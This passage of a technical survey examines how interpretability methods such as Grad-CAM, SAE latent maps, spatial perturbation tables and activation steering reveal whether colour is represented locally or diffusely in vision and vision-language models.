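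Rescaling each heat map separately hides how strong the response was. Suppose the colour photograph gives a map with a peak of 2, and the grey copy gives a map of the same shape with a peak of 0.02. After rescaling, the two maps look identical, although removing the colour removed 99% of the response.

Many programs also subtract the lowest value before dividing by the range. The diffuse map in the first section contains only fours and fives, so this turns every four into 0 and every five into 1, and an almost even response appears as a map with nine black cells. Dividing only by the maximum gives values of 0.8 and 1, so the map still looks almost even. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the raw numbers and showing the colour and grey versions on one scale that starts at zero.

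Grad-CAM removes negative values from its maps, which usually makes a response look narrower. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because negative values are likely to belong to other categories, and without this step their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. In a colour map, however, negative values can be part of the colour response. If a probe for red adds redness and subtracts greenness, a lawn behind the mug lowers the score, but the map shows the lawn as black, the same as a region that has no effect.

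The ReLU step can also hide a diffuse response, because it comes after the channels are summed. Suppose one channel carries the mug's red and contributes 0.5 at every position, while a texture channel contributes −0.6 on the table and nothing on the mug. The sum is 0.5 on the mug and −0.1 on the table. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the heat map shows a sharply outlined mug on a black background, even though the red signal is equally strong everywhere.

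### Transformers and sparse-autoencoder features

To draw a Grad-CAM map for a vision transformer, a researcher drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in their original grid. The choice of layer needs more care than in a convolutional network. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last layer do not affect the output, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The researcher has to use the patch tokens from before the last layer's attention step instead.

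Normalisation causes a further problem. Standard vision transformers rescale every token before attention, which removes differences in length. Ma and colleagues' background tokens were about nine times as long as the object tokens, but they lose that advantage at this step. Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights at every position, so these long tokens can dominate a map made before normalisation. HiResCAM also fails on unnormalised tokens. Lengthening a patch token at the entrance to the last layer does not change the class token, so the products of gradient and activation sum to zero at every patch. Mapping the normalised tokens avoids both problems, but a bright patch may still hold colour that earlier layers mixed in from elsewhere in the image.

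In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) adapted Grad-CAM to the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and called the variant Grad-FAM. Flovik trained one SAE on the pooled features of a ResNet-18 and another on the class token of a ViT-B/16. Grad-FAM uses a latent's activation as $y$ and follows the Grad-CAM calculation until the last step, where it takes the absolute value instead of removing negative values. It does this because these latents can be negative or positive, and a strong influence in either direction is of interest.

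The SAE's encoder is linear and, for the ResNet, its input is a mean over positions. If the mapped layer feeds the pooling directly, the gradient is again the same at every position. The Grad-FAM map then equals the magnitude of the latent's value at each position, apart from the encoder's constant. This is useful for mapping an SAE that received only pooled vectors, but it adds no evidence about which positions matter. For the vision transformer, the gradient has to pass back through attention, so this simplification doesn't apply.

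Taking the absolute value keeps negative responses in the map but hides their sign. For a latent that is positive for red and negative for green, the map would highlight a tomato and its leaves equally. Using two colours in the map, one for each sign, would distinguish the two.

Flovik's examples are of objects and their parts, not colours. Maps for a photograph of a golf ball highlighted the ball, its surface texture and parts of the club. The transformer's maps highlighted a church and a spaniel. Flovik also edited the classifier's weights to suppress the "church" latent, which reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This is good evidence that the latent matters to the classification. But the edit changed weights applied after pooling, so it doesn't test whether the maps locate the latent correctly.

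### Tests of whether the maps are faithful

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a faithful map should at least change when the network's learned weights do. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

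Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The companion paper on Grad-CAM had earlier presented Guided Grad-CAM as more faithful than Guided Backpropagation because its maps agreed better with the effect of covering patches of the image, but both rank correlations were weak (0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation).

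Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 one of the similarity measures, which compares the structure of two images, gave its maps about the same high similarity as those of the two methods that failed. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. Grad-CAM's maps for Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network depended on its weights but still highlighted a region that the network could not use.

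More recent work repeats the randomisation test and adds tests that alter the image. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels, starting with those brightest on the heat map. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test, described earlier, does the reverse. "Average drop" is the loss of confidence when the researcher keeps only the highlighted area.

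*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ gave compact maps that followed the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond it.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 |
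| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% |

The broader maps did better on all three measures. The average drop is the weakest evidence because it favours broad maps by construction. A map that is fully bright everywhere leaves the image intact and so causes no drop. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave the measure out of their own tests, citing an earlier critique. Deletion and insertion depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so they support the claim better, although the differences on these two measures are smaller.

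*AgroVisNet* (2026) obtained a similar result with a network that identifies plant diseases. Grad-CAM had an average drop of 41.5%, compared with 61.6% for the other attribution method, and its maps became nearly uniform when random weights replaced those in the classifier and the last stage. Such maps would look like a diffuse response, so a broad map from a trained network is worth comparing with one from a randomised copy.

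In *DD-CAM* (2026), which tested several methods on three convolutional networks with linear classifiers, more compact maps were also not always more faithful. The paper's own method, which searches for a minimal set of units that preserves the decision, had a complexity score of 0.2137 and an average drop of 0.1393. Layer-CAM, which weights each position by its own gradient, gave slightly more compact maps, with a complexity of 0.1880, but they were less faithful, with a higher average drop.

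Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a method that lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They treat the gradients as a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM averages over positions, which amounts to assuming that each channel's gradient is the same at every position. The researchers prove that this never reproduces the gradients better than the best single spatial pattern found by singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple patterns. Their method keeps a few such patterns, while Grad-CAM keeps only a uniform one and HiResCAM keeps them all.

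They measured how much of each map's brightness fell on the target, relative to the target's share of the image. A uniform map scores 1. With a single layer, the typical score on brain scans with tumours was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for their method. On everyday photographs the scores were 1.53, 1.63 and 1.72. Their method scored higher than HiResCAM although it discarded most of the gradient's energy. A map can therefore locate the target better without matching the network's gradients more closely, which supports Draelos and Carin's warning about judging maps by overlap.

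The ranking of methods also varies between networks. In *DeepFaith* (2025), whose tests included a transformer and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's average rank was slightly better than Score-CAM's in some tasks and slightly worse in another. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to 90 saved states of three convolutional networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. One standard measure of faithfulness did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy, so a network that names colours well may still produce untrustworthy heat maps.

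None of these evaluations isolates colour, and deletion and insertion alter an object's shape as well.

### Saliency in colour-constancy networks

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (Rizzo, Conati and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test on a colour task, using networks that estimate the colour of the light in a video. It studied weights within the network that researchers often display as heat maps, not Grad-CAM. One type was attention, which a separate module computes. The other was confidence, as in Hu and colleagues' pooling method, where it comes from an extra channel alongside the other feature maps.

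They built nine models that weight positions within a frame, whole frames, or both, using attention, confidence or a combination of the two. They trained and tested the models on 600 phone videos, with four splits of the data.

Rizzo and colleagues first replaced the learned weights with random ones. Errors rose significantly in all nine models, so the weights affected the estimates. Their second test was whether the weights carry information about how parts of the input relate to each other. They trained simplified models in which linear layers replaced the layers that combine positions or frames, and then gave these models the weights from the full models. A simplified model passed if it did better with the full model's weights than with its own, and better than the full model did with random weights.

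Only three configurations passed. All three used confidence to weight positions, and none relied on attention alone. Rizzo and colleagues suggest that confidence is tied more closely to the estimate because the network learns it together with the other features. They also suggest that the attention models, which have about three times as many parameters, may be able to compensate for their attention weights. The study covers one task and one dataset, so it offers modest support for trusting confidence maps and a reason to be wary of attention maps.

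Even a faithful confidence map gives little information about how far a colour representation spreads, because a network can base an estimate on a few regions and still store it at every position.

### What broad and narrow maps support

A broad Grad-CAM map is evidence that, in this image and layer, channels with a positive overall effect on $y$ are active over a wide area. If $y$ is a class score or the output of a probe that uses many channels, those channels may respond to texture or shape, so breadth alone is not evidence of diffuse colour. The evidence is stronger if the map is for a single colour feature, the red covers a small part of the image, and the raw values are lower across the whole grid in the grey copy. A broad HiResCAM map also indicates that a wide range of positions contributes to $y$, which is exact for a linear readout and approximate otherwise.

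A narrow Grad-CAM map indicates that the positive part of the weighted sum is concentrated in a few places. If the map comes from the layer before mean pooling and a linear readout, and $y$ is the raw score, the dark positions did not raise $y$ on balance. They may still have lowered it, or held a colour signal that other channels cancelled. For any other layer or readout, a dark position may have raised $y$, as the blank map for colour contrast shows.

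Neither kind of map shows which pixels caused the response, because earlier layers may already have copied information about the mug's red to one patch of the table or to all of them.

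## Changing colour in one place and measuring the response everywhere

If the researcher changes the colour at one place in an image and keeps brightness and shape the same, any change in the activations comes from that colour change. Repeating this at every place shows directly whether a feature is localised, diffuse or displaced. A heat map is made from a single unaltered image, so the researcher has to infer which part of the image produced the response.

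### A table of places and responses

1. Start with a grey image, either a plain field or the grey copy of a photograph.
2. Make two versions with a small square at position $q$. The square is red in one and grey in the other, with the same brightness and size.
3. Run both versions through the network and record the feature at every position $p$.
4. Subtract the grey version's values from the red version's:

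$$R(p,q) = A_k(p \mid \text{red at } q) - A_k(p \mid \text{grey at } q).$$

5. Move the square to the next position and repeat until every $q$ has a column.

A 14×14 grid needs 392 images. The scheme is a derivation from the definitions of localised, diffuse and displaced, not a published result.

The grey square cancels any response to a square as such, a control that the patch-insertion test for attribution lacks. Its luminance has to match that of the red square. On a standard screen, full red has the same luminance as a grey of about 127 out of 255, while averaging red's three channels gives 85, which is much darker. The background should be a different grey from the square, or the grey square will be invisible and only the red one will have an outline.

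Suppose the image is a strip of four positions with the square at position 2. A feature's responses at the four positions are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 2 when the square is grey, and 1.5, 9, 1.5 and 2 when it is red. Subtracting the grey responses from the red ones removes the constant 2 at position 4 and leaves 1, 8, 1 and 0, which form the second column of the "localised" table below.

```
               localised       diffuse         displaced
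square at q:   1  2  3  4      1  2  3  4      1  2  3  4

p = 1          8  1  0  0      2  2  2  2      0  0  0  0
p = 2          1  8  1  0      2  2  2  2      0  0  0  0
p = 3          0  1  8  1      2  2  2  2      0  0  0  0
p = 4          0  0  1  8      2  2  2  2      6  6  6  6
```

Each column of the table shows where a feature is active when the red is at $q$, and each row shows which parts of the image can drive the feature at position $p$. The localised feature's responses lie on or next to the diagonal. The diffuse feature's responses fill every row, while the displaced feature's responses stay in one row wherever the red is.

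Testing the red square in only one place is not enough. In the last column of the displaced table, the square and the response are both at position 4, so the response looks perfectly localised.

Two summaries are useful on larger grids. One is the share of the total response that falls at or next to the square. It is 1 for the localised table, 0.63 for the diffuse one and 0.5 for the displaced one. The last two figures are high only because the square and its neighbours cover at least half of a strip of four. On a 14×14 grid, an evenly diffuse feature would have a share of at most 9/196, or about 0.05. The other summary is the total of each row, which is 9, 10, 10 and 9 for the localised feature, 8 throughout for the diffuse one, and 0, 0, 0 and 24 for the displaced one. If red suppresses the feature at some positions, both summaries should use absolute values.

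If the effects of separate squares add up, the row totals equal the response to a plain red field. The localised and diffuse features would then give nearly the same even map, which is the problem with flat fields described in the first section. To check whether the effects add up, the researcher can show two red squares at once and compare the response with the sum of their columns. For a double-opponent unit, the effects of adjacent squares would not add up, because joining the squares removes the boundary the unit responds to.

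The same method works on photographs. The researcher outlines one object, changes its hue without changing the lightness of any pixel, and compares the activations with those for a grey version of the object. Each column then stands for an object instead of a grid cell.

In a related experiment, *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well probes could read the colour of each cell in a grid from the frozen vision encoders of two vision-language models. Accuracy fell as the number of colours rose from three to ten, but the encoders' blind spots stayed in the same places. This does not classify any single feature, but it suggests that some diagonal entries could be weak because of their position in the frame, which is a reason to test every $q$ rather than a sample.

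### Enlarging the coloured area

A shorter test keeps the red square in one place and makes it bigger. The researcher records the feature's maximum, its mean, and its value at one position far from the square. The table gives the expected values for four idealised features on a 14×14 grid as the square grows from 4 to 16 to 64 positions. Like $R(p,q)$, these values are derived and not measured.

| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Distant position |
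|---|---|---|---|
| Localised: 8 wherever there is red | 8, 8, 8 | 0.16, 0.65, 2.61 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Diffuse: 8 times the image's average redness | 0.16, 0.65, 2.61 | 0.16, 0.65, 2.61 | 0.16, 0.65, 2.61 |
| Diffuse: 2 everywhere if any red is present | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Displaced: 6 at two fixed positions | 6, 6, 6 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0, or 6 at those two |

The localised feature and the averaging one have identical means at every size, but the distant position separates them.

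Attention would produce a pattern between the two diffuse rows. Suppose a distant token gives each red patch ten times as much attention as any other patch. Red patches then receive 0.17 of its attention when there are 4 of them, 0.47 when there are 16 and 0.83 when there are 64, so the token's response rises quickly at first and then levels off.

If a unit responds only to colour boundaries, its mean response roughly doubles at each step in the table, because the square's outline doubles while its area quadruples. In a convolutional network, the distant position has to be far enough away that its receptive field includes none of the red square, even at the square's largest size. Otherwise, a localised feature will seem to spread.

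### Removing or adding colour at chosen positions

$R(p,q)$ shows where a colour signal arrives, but later layers may ignore it there. Testing readout means changing the activations and leaving the image alone. For a feature with direction $w$ of length one, the edit is

$$h'(p) = h(p) - m(p)\,\bigl(w \cdot h(p) - g(p)\bigr)\,w,$$

where $m(p)$ is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, and $g(p)$ is the feature's value at that position in the grey copy of the image. At the chosen positions the feature takes its grey value, and everything at right angles to $w$ stays as it was. The researcher makes the edit on the object only, then on the background only, then on both, and each time checks whether the output still reports red.

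| Removing the colour changes the output when the edit covers | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The object, but not the background alone | Later layers read the colour at the object |
| The background, but not the object alone | Later layers read it from the background |
| Either one alone | Later layers need both |
| Only both together | Each holds enough of the colour by itself |
| Neither, even together | The output does not depend on this feature |

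An edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that a position doesn't matter, because other positions may hold enough colour information on their own. Suppose the network answers "red" whenever total redness exceeds 3, and the mug's tokens and the table's tokens supply 5 each. Removing either contribution leaves 5, so the answer stays "red" even though the network was using both. The reverse edit helps here. It gives the mug's tokens in the grey photograph the feature values they have in the red one, to see whether the answer becomes "red".

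The five units that *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* validated would be good first subjects because its protocol already included ablation.

If the network's output is itself a map, the researcher can also see where it changes. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with DINOv2 and a linear readout that labels every patch. They encoded each patch token with an SAE, noted the reconstruction error, changed one latent, decoded the result, added the error back, and ran the rest of the network. Adding the error back means that the whole edit comes down to

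$$h'(p) = h(p) + \bigl(A_k'(p) - A_k(p)\bigr)\,d_k,$$

where $A_k'(p)$ is the latent's new value and $d_k$ its direction. Anything that the SAE failed to capture survives.

In one experiment on a beach photograph, a "sand" latent was suppressed at every patch. The readout relabelled the sand as earth or water, and the rest of the scene hardly changed. If suppression meant setting the latent to zero, it directly changed only the patches where the latent was active, so the small change elsewhere indicates that the latent was active mainly on the sand. It also indicates that the one remaining transformer layer did not carry the change far. Repeating the experiment with a "red" latent and a readout that names each patch's colour would test colour directly.

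Their colour experiments used whole-image labels instead. A linear classifier on CLIP's class token sorted birds into 200 species with 79.9% accuracy. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" latent, the prediction for a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing "red feathers" changed the prediction for a purple finch to field sparrow. In each case the new species resembles the old one without the colour, which is good evidence that these latents influence the classifier as their labels suggest. But Stevens and colleagues picked the examples by hand and gave no success rate. They also did not compare edits on the bird with edits on the background, so the experiments do not show where in the image the colour information is represented.

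### Steering the colour that a model reports

Savietto and colleagues measured how often the colour swaps from the section on probes succeeded. For source colour $A$ and target colour $B$, the edit is

$$h'(p) = h(p) - \bigl(h(p) \cdot v_A\bigr)\,v_A + \bigl(h(p) \cdot v_A\bigr)\,v_B.$$

The edit covers all tokens, but its size depends on how much of $A$ each token already has. If a rose token has a redness of 8 and a leaf token 0.5, the rose token receives 8 units of blue and the leaf token half a unit. Because the edit changes the colour wherever it is represented, its success cannot show whether the colour was localised. Applying the edit to the rose tokens alone, and then to all the other tokens alone, would show this.

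On 60 photographs, with five target colours each, directions found by averaging activations changed the reported colour in 84.7% of attempts for Qwen, 88.4% for InternVL and 95.7% for Gemma. Directions from trained probes succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts for Qwen and Gemma, although those probes had detected colours in new test images with at least 99.6% accuracy.

A stricter test used scenes with several coloured shapes. Steering from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, counted as a success only if the model reported the triangle, stopped reporting the square, and still reported a third, control object. Steering with the averaged directions succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL. These successes are only weak evidence that the effect was local, because the control object shared neither colour nor shape with the other two, so its tokens may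 have had little of the source direction to replace.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits each edit to one object's tokens. The edits add or subtract a direction that marks an object as the one a question asks about. In a photograph, adding this direction at one object and subtracting it at another switched the model's answer from one object to the other. The same procedure could be used with a colour direction instead.

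The readout in these models may also bypass the image grid. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) used two images of the same pair of objects in the same positions, but with their colours exchanged. Swapping the activations of the colour words in the question changed which object the model linked to a colour, mainly in the intermediate layers, while swapping those for the word "backpack" had no effect. The paper suggests that the colour words stored the location of their colour. Editing the image tokens after that transfer could fail even if the colour had been perfectly localised a few layers earlier.

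### Concept circuits

Two studies from 2026 follow concepts from layer to layer. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set one SAE concept to zero in a CLIP layer, ran the next layer, and measured how much each concept in that layer dropped. In their example of a school bus, "yellow", "green" and "white" appear in the first layers, and "vehicle", "bus" and "school" appear later. They also display a "yellow" concept as a map over the image, but only as an illustration, not as a measure of locality.

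Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, replaced the SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens separately. Their school bus circuit also runs from colours and textures through parts such as wheels to whole objects. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$I_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s},$$

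where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations. To keep the circuit readable, they sum these influences over token positions. A "yellow" node could thus stand for a feature active on the bus or for one active all over the picture.

Keeping the positions separate would give an approximate version of $R(p,q)$ between two layers, with an entry for the effect of yellow at $q$ on a later feature at $p$. But Chen, Li and Peng note that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly. This is a drawback here because attention is the operation that could carry colour across the image.

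### Colour in the latents of image generators

Text-to-image generators provide the most detailed evidence from editing colour, but they are a different kind of network. Many work on a compressed grid of latent vectors. An autoencoder's encoder turns an image into this grid, and its decoder turns the grid back into an image. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the colour of every pixel, which favours keeping colours in place in a way that training a classifier does not. Results for its latents therefore do not carry over to CLIP or DINOv2.

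In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 plain images with the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX.1 and averaged each image's latents over all positions. Three directions accounted for all the variation between the averages. One ran from dark to light, and the hues formed a circle in the plane of the other two, with stronger colours further from the centre.

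Plain images and averaging both discard spatial information, but a later experiment in the same study restores some of it. Pach and colleagues used a fixed formula to convert each latent position into a colour, then compared the resulting grid with the finished picture. For pictures of single objects, the error was 12 per pixel and 10 for the picture's average colour, on a scale where 1 is a barely visible difference. If every position had held only the overall colour, the error per pixel should have been much larger than the error for the average, so the latents seem to hold colour locally.

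In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) encoded natural images, added a constant $\delta$ to one latent channel at every position, and decoded the result. The images changed colour but kept their content. This worked in the autoencoders of five generators, which had between 4 and 32 channels. Changing one channel usually shifted a mixture of colours. In autoencoders with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opposed pairs of colours.

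A constant offset has the same limitation as a plain red field. Suppose the decoded colour at position $p$ is a weighted sum of the latents, $\sum_q K(p,q)\,z(q)$. Adding $\delta$ everywhere changes it by

$$\delta \sum_q K(p,q),$$

which depends only on the row total of $K$. A decoder that takes each colour from one latent position and one that averages over the whole grid could therefore respond identically.

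Offsets limited to a region are more informative, and both studies used them. When Pach and colleagues edited only the patches of the target object, the average colour error fell from 42 to 14, compared with 16 when they edited the whole image. In selected examples, they gave two neighbouring objects, such as a dog and a cat, different colours at once. When Santamaria and colleagues added offsets inside an object's outline during generation, FLUX produced the requested colour in 81.20% of cases on a benchmark of finely graded colours, compared with 51.96% for the best earlier method.

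An offset inside a region is enough to recolour that region. It is less certain that the offset recolours *only* that region, because neither study reports the colour change outside the outline. In Pach and colleagues' pictures, recolouring a crystal ball also changed its reflection on the table and the smoke around it, but they made that edit at step 9 of 50, so the generator had many steps left to adapt the scene. Edits at the last step left sharp boundaries along the patches, as a strictly local decoder would. To measure the spread, a researcher could encode a photograph, offset one region, decode it without any generation steps, and plot the colour change against distance from the outline.

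Santamaria and colleagues object that earlier work with plain images, including Pach and colleagues', shows where colours are mapped but not how the network encodes them alongside the spatial content of real images. Their own measurements support the objection. Small offsets changed colour and left structure almost intact, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. The same channels carry both colour and structure, which plain images can't show because they have no structure. The objection applies less to Pach and colleagues' tests on generated pictures, which contain objects.

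### Unnatural images and damaged activations

A red square on a grey field resembles few training images, so a network may treat it differently from a red mug. The usual remedy is to recolour objects in photographs, but then what the network has learned about those objects can affect its response. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that vision encoders may infer a concept from its context even after researchers erase its pixels. A network might therefore keep some of its "red" response to a fire hydrant recoloured grey, which would make $R(p,q)$ too small. Using objects with no usual colour, such as mugs and cars, reduces this problem.

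There is also no neutral way to remove a colour. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that removing any visual concept means filling the area with something else, which may introduce a new concept. Grey is a colour too, and a grey strawberry looks strange. If a feature changes across the whole image when a strawberry turns grey, the cause could be the strangeness rather than the missing red. Turning the strawberry blue and then green helps to separate the two, because a feature for red should respond about equally to both. A result is more convincing if it holds for both plain squares and several kinds of photograph.

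Editing activations can likewise push a network into a state that no image would produce. Zero may be an unusual value for a feature, so researchers often substitute the feature's average over many images. The value from the grey copy, used in the formula above, is better because it comes from almost the same image. Random edits of the same size show how much damage any edit would do. When Chen, Li and Peng set ten important concepts per class to their averages, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they did the same to random concepts, accuracy was 66%.

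A colour edit also needs to be selective. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) removed the hue subspace from an autoencoder for single colours, which has no spatial grid. This made the reconstruction of every chromatic colour worse but preserved black, white and grey. The equivalent check for a vision network is whether it can still name an object's shape after an edit that stops it from naming the object's colour.

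*Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) found that a single direction could suppress an object in a vision-language model but not reliably insert one. Copying one vector to many tokens can give them the right average while erasing the normal variation between them. Tokens sampled with realistic variation worked about as well as tokens transplanted from a real object. Savietto and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction works better for colour than for objects, at least when the object is already present and the edit varies with each token's own activation. If adding the same "red" vector to every mug token has no effect, the researcher should transplant the tokens of a real red mug before concluding that later layers do not use colour from those tokens.
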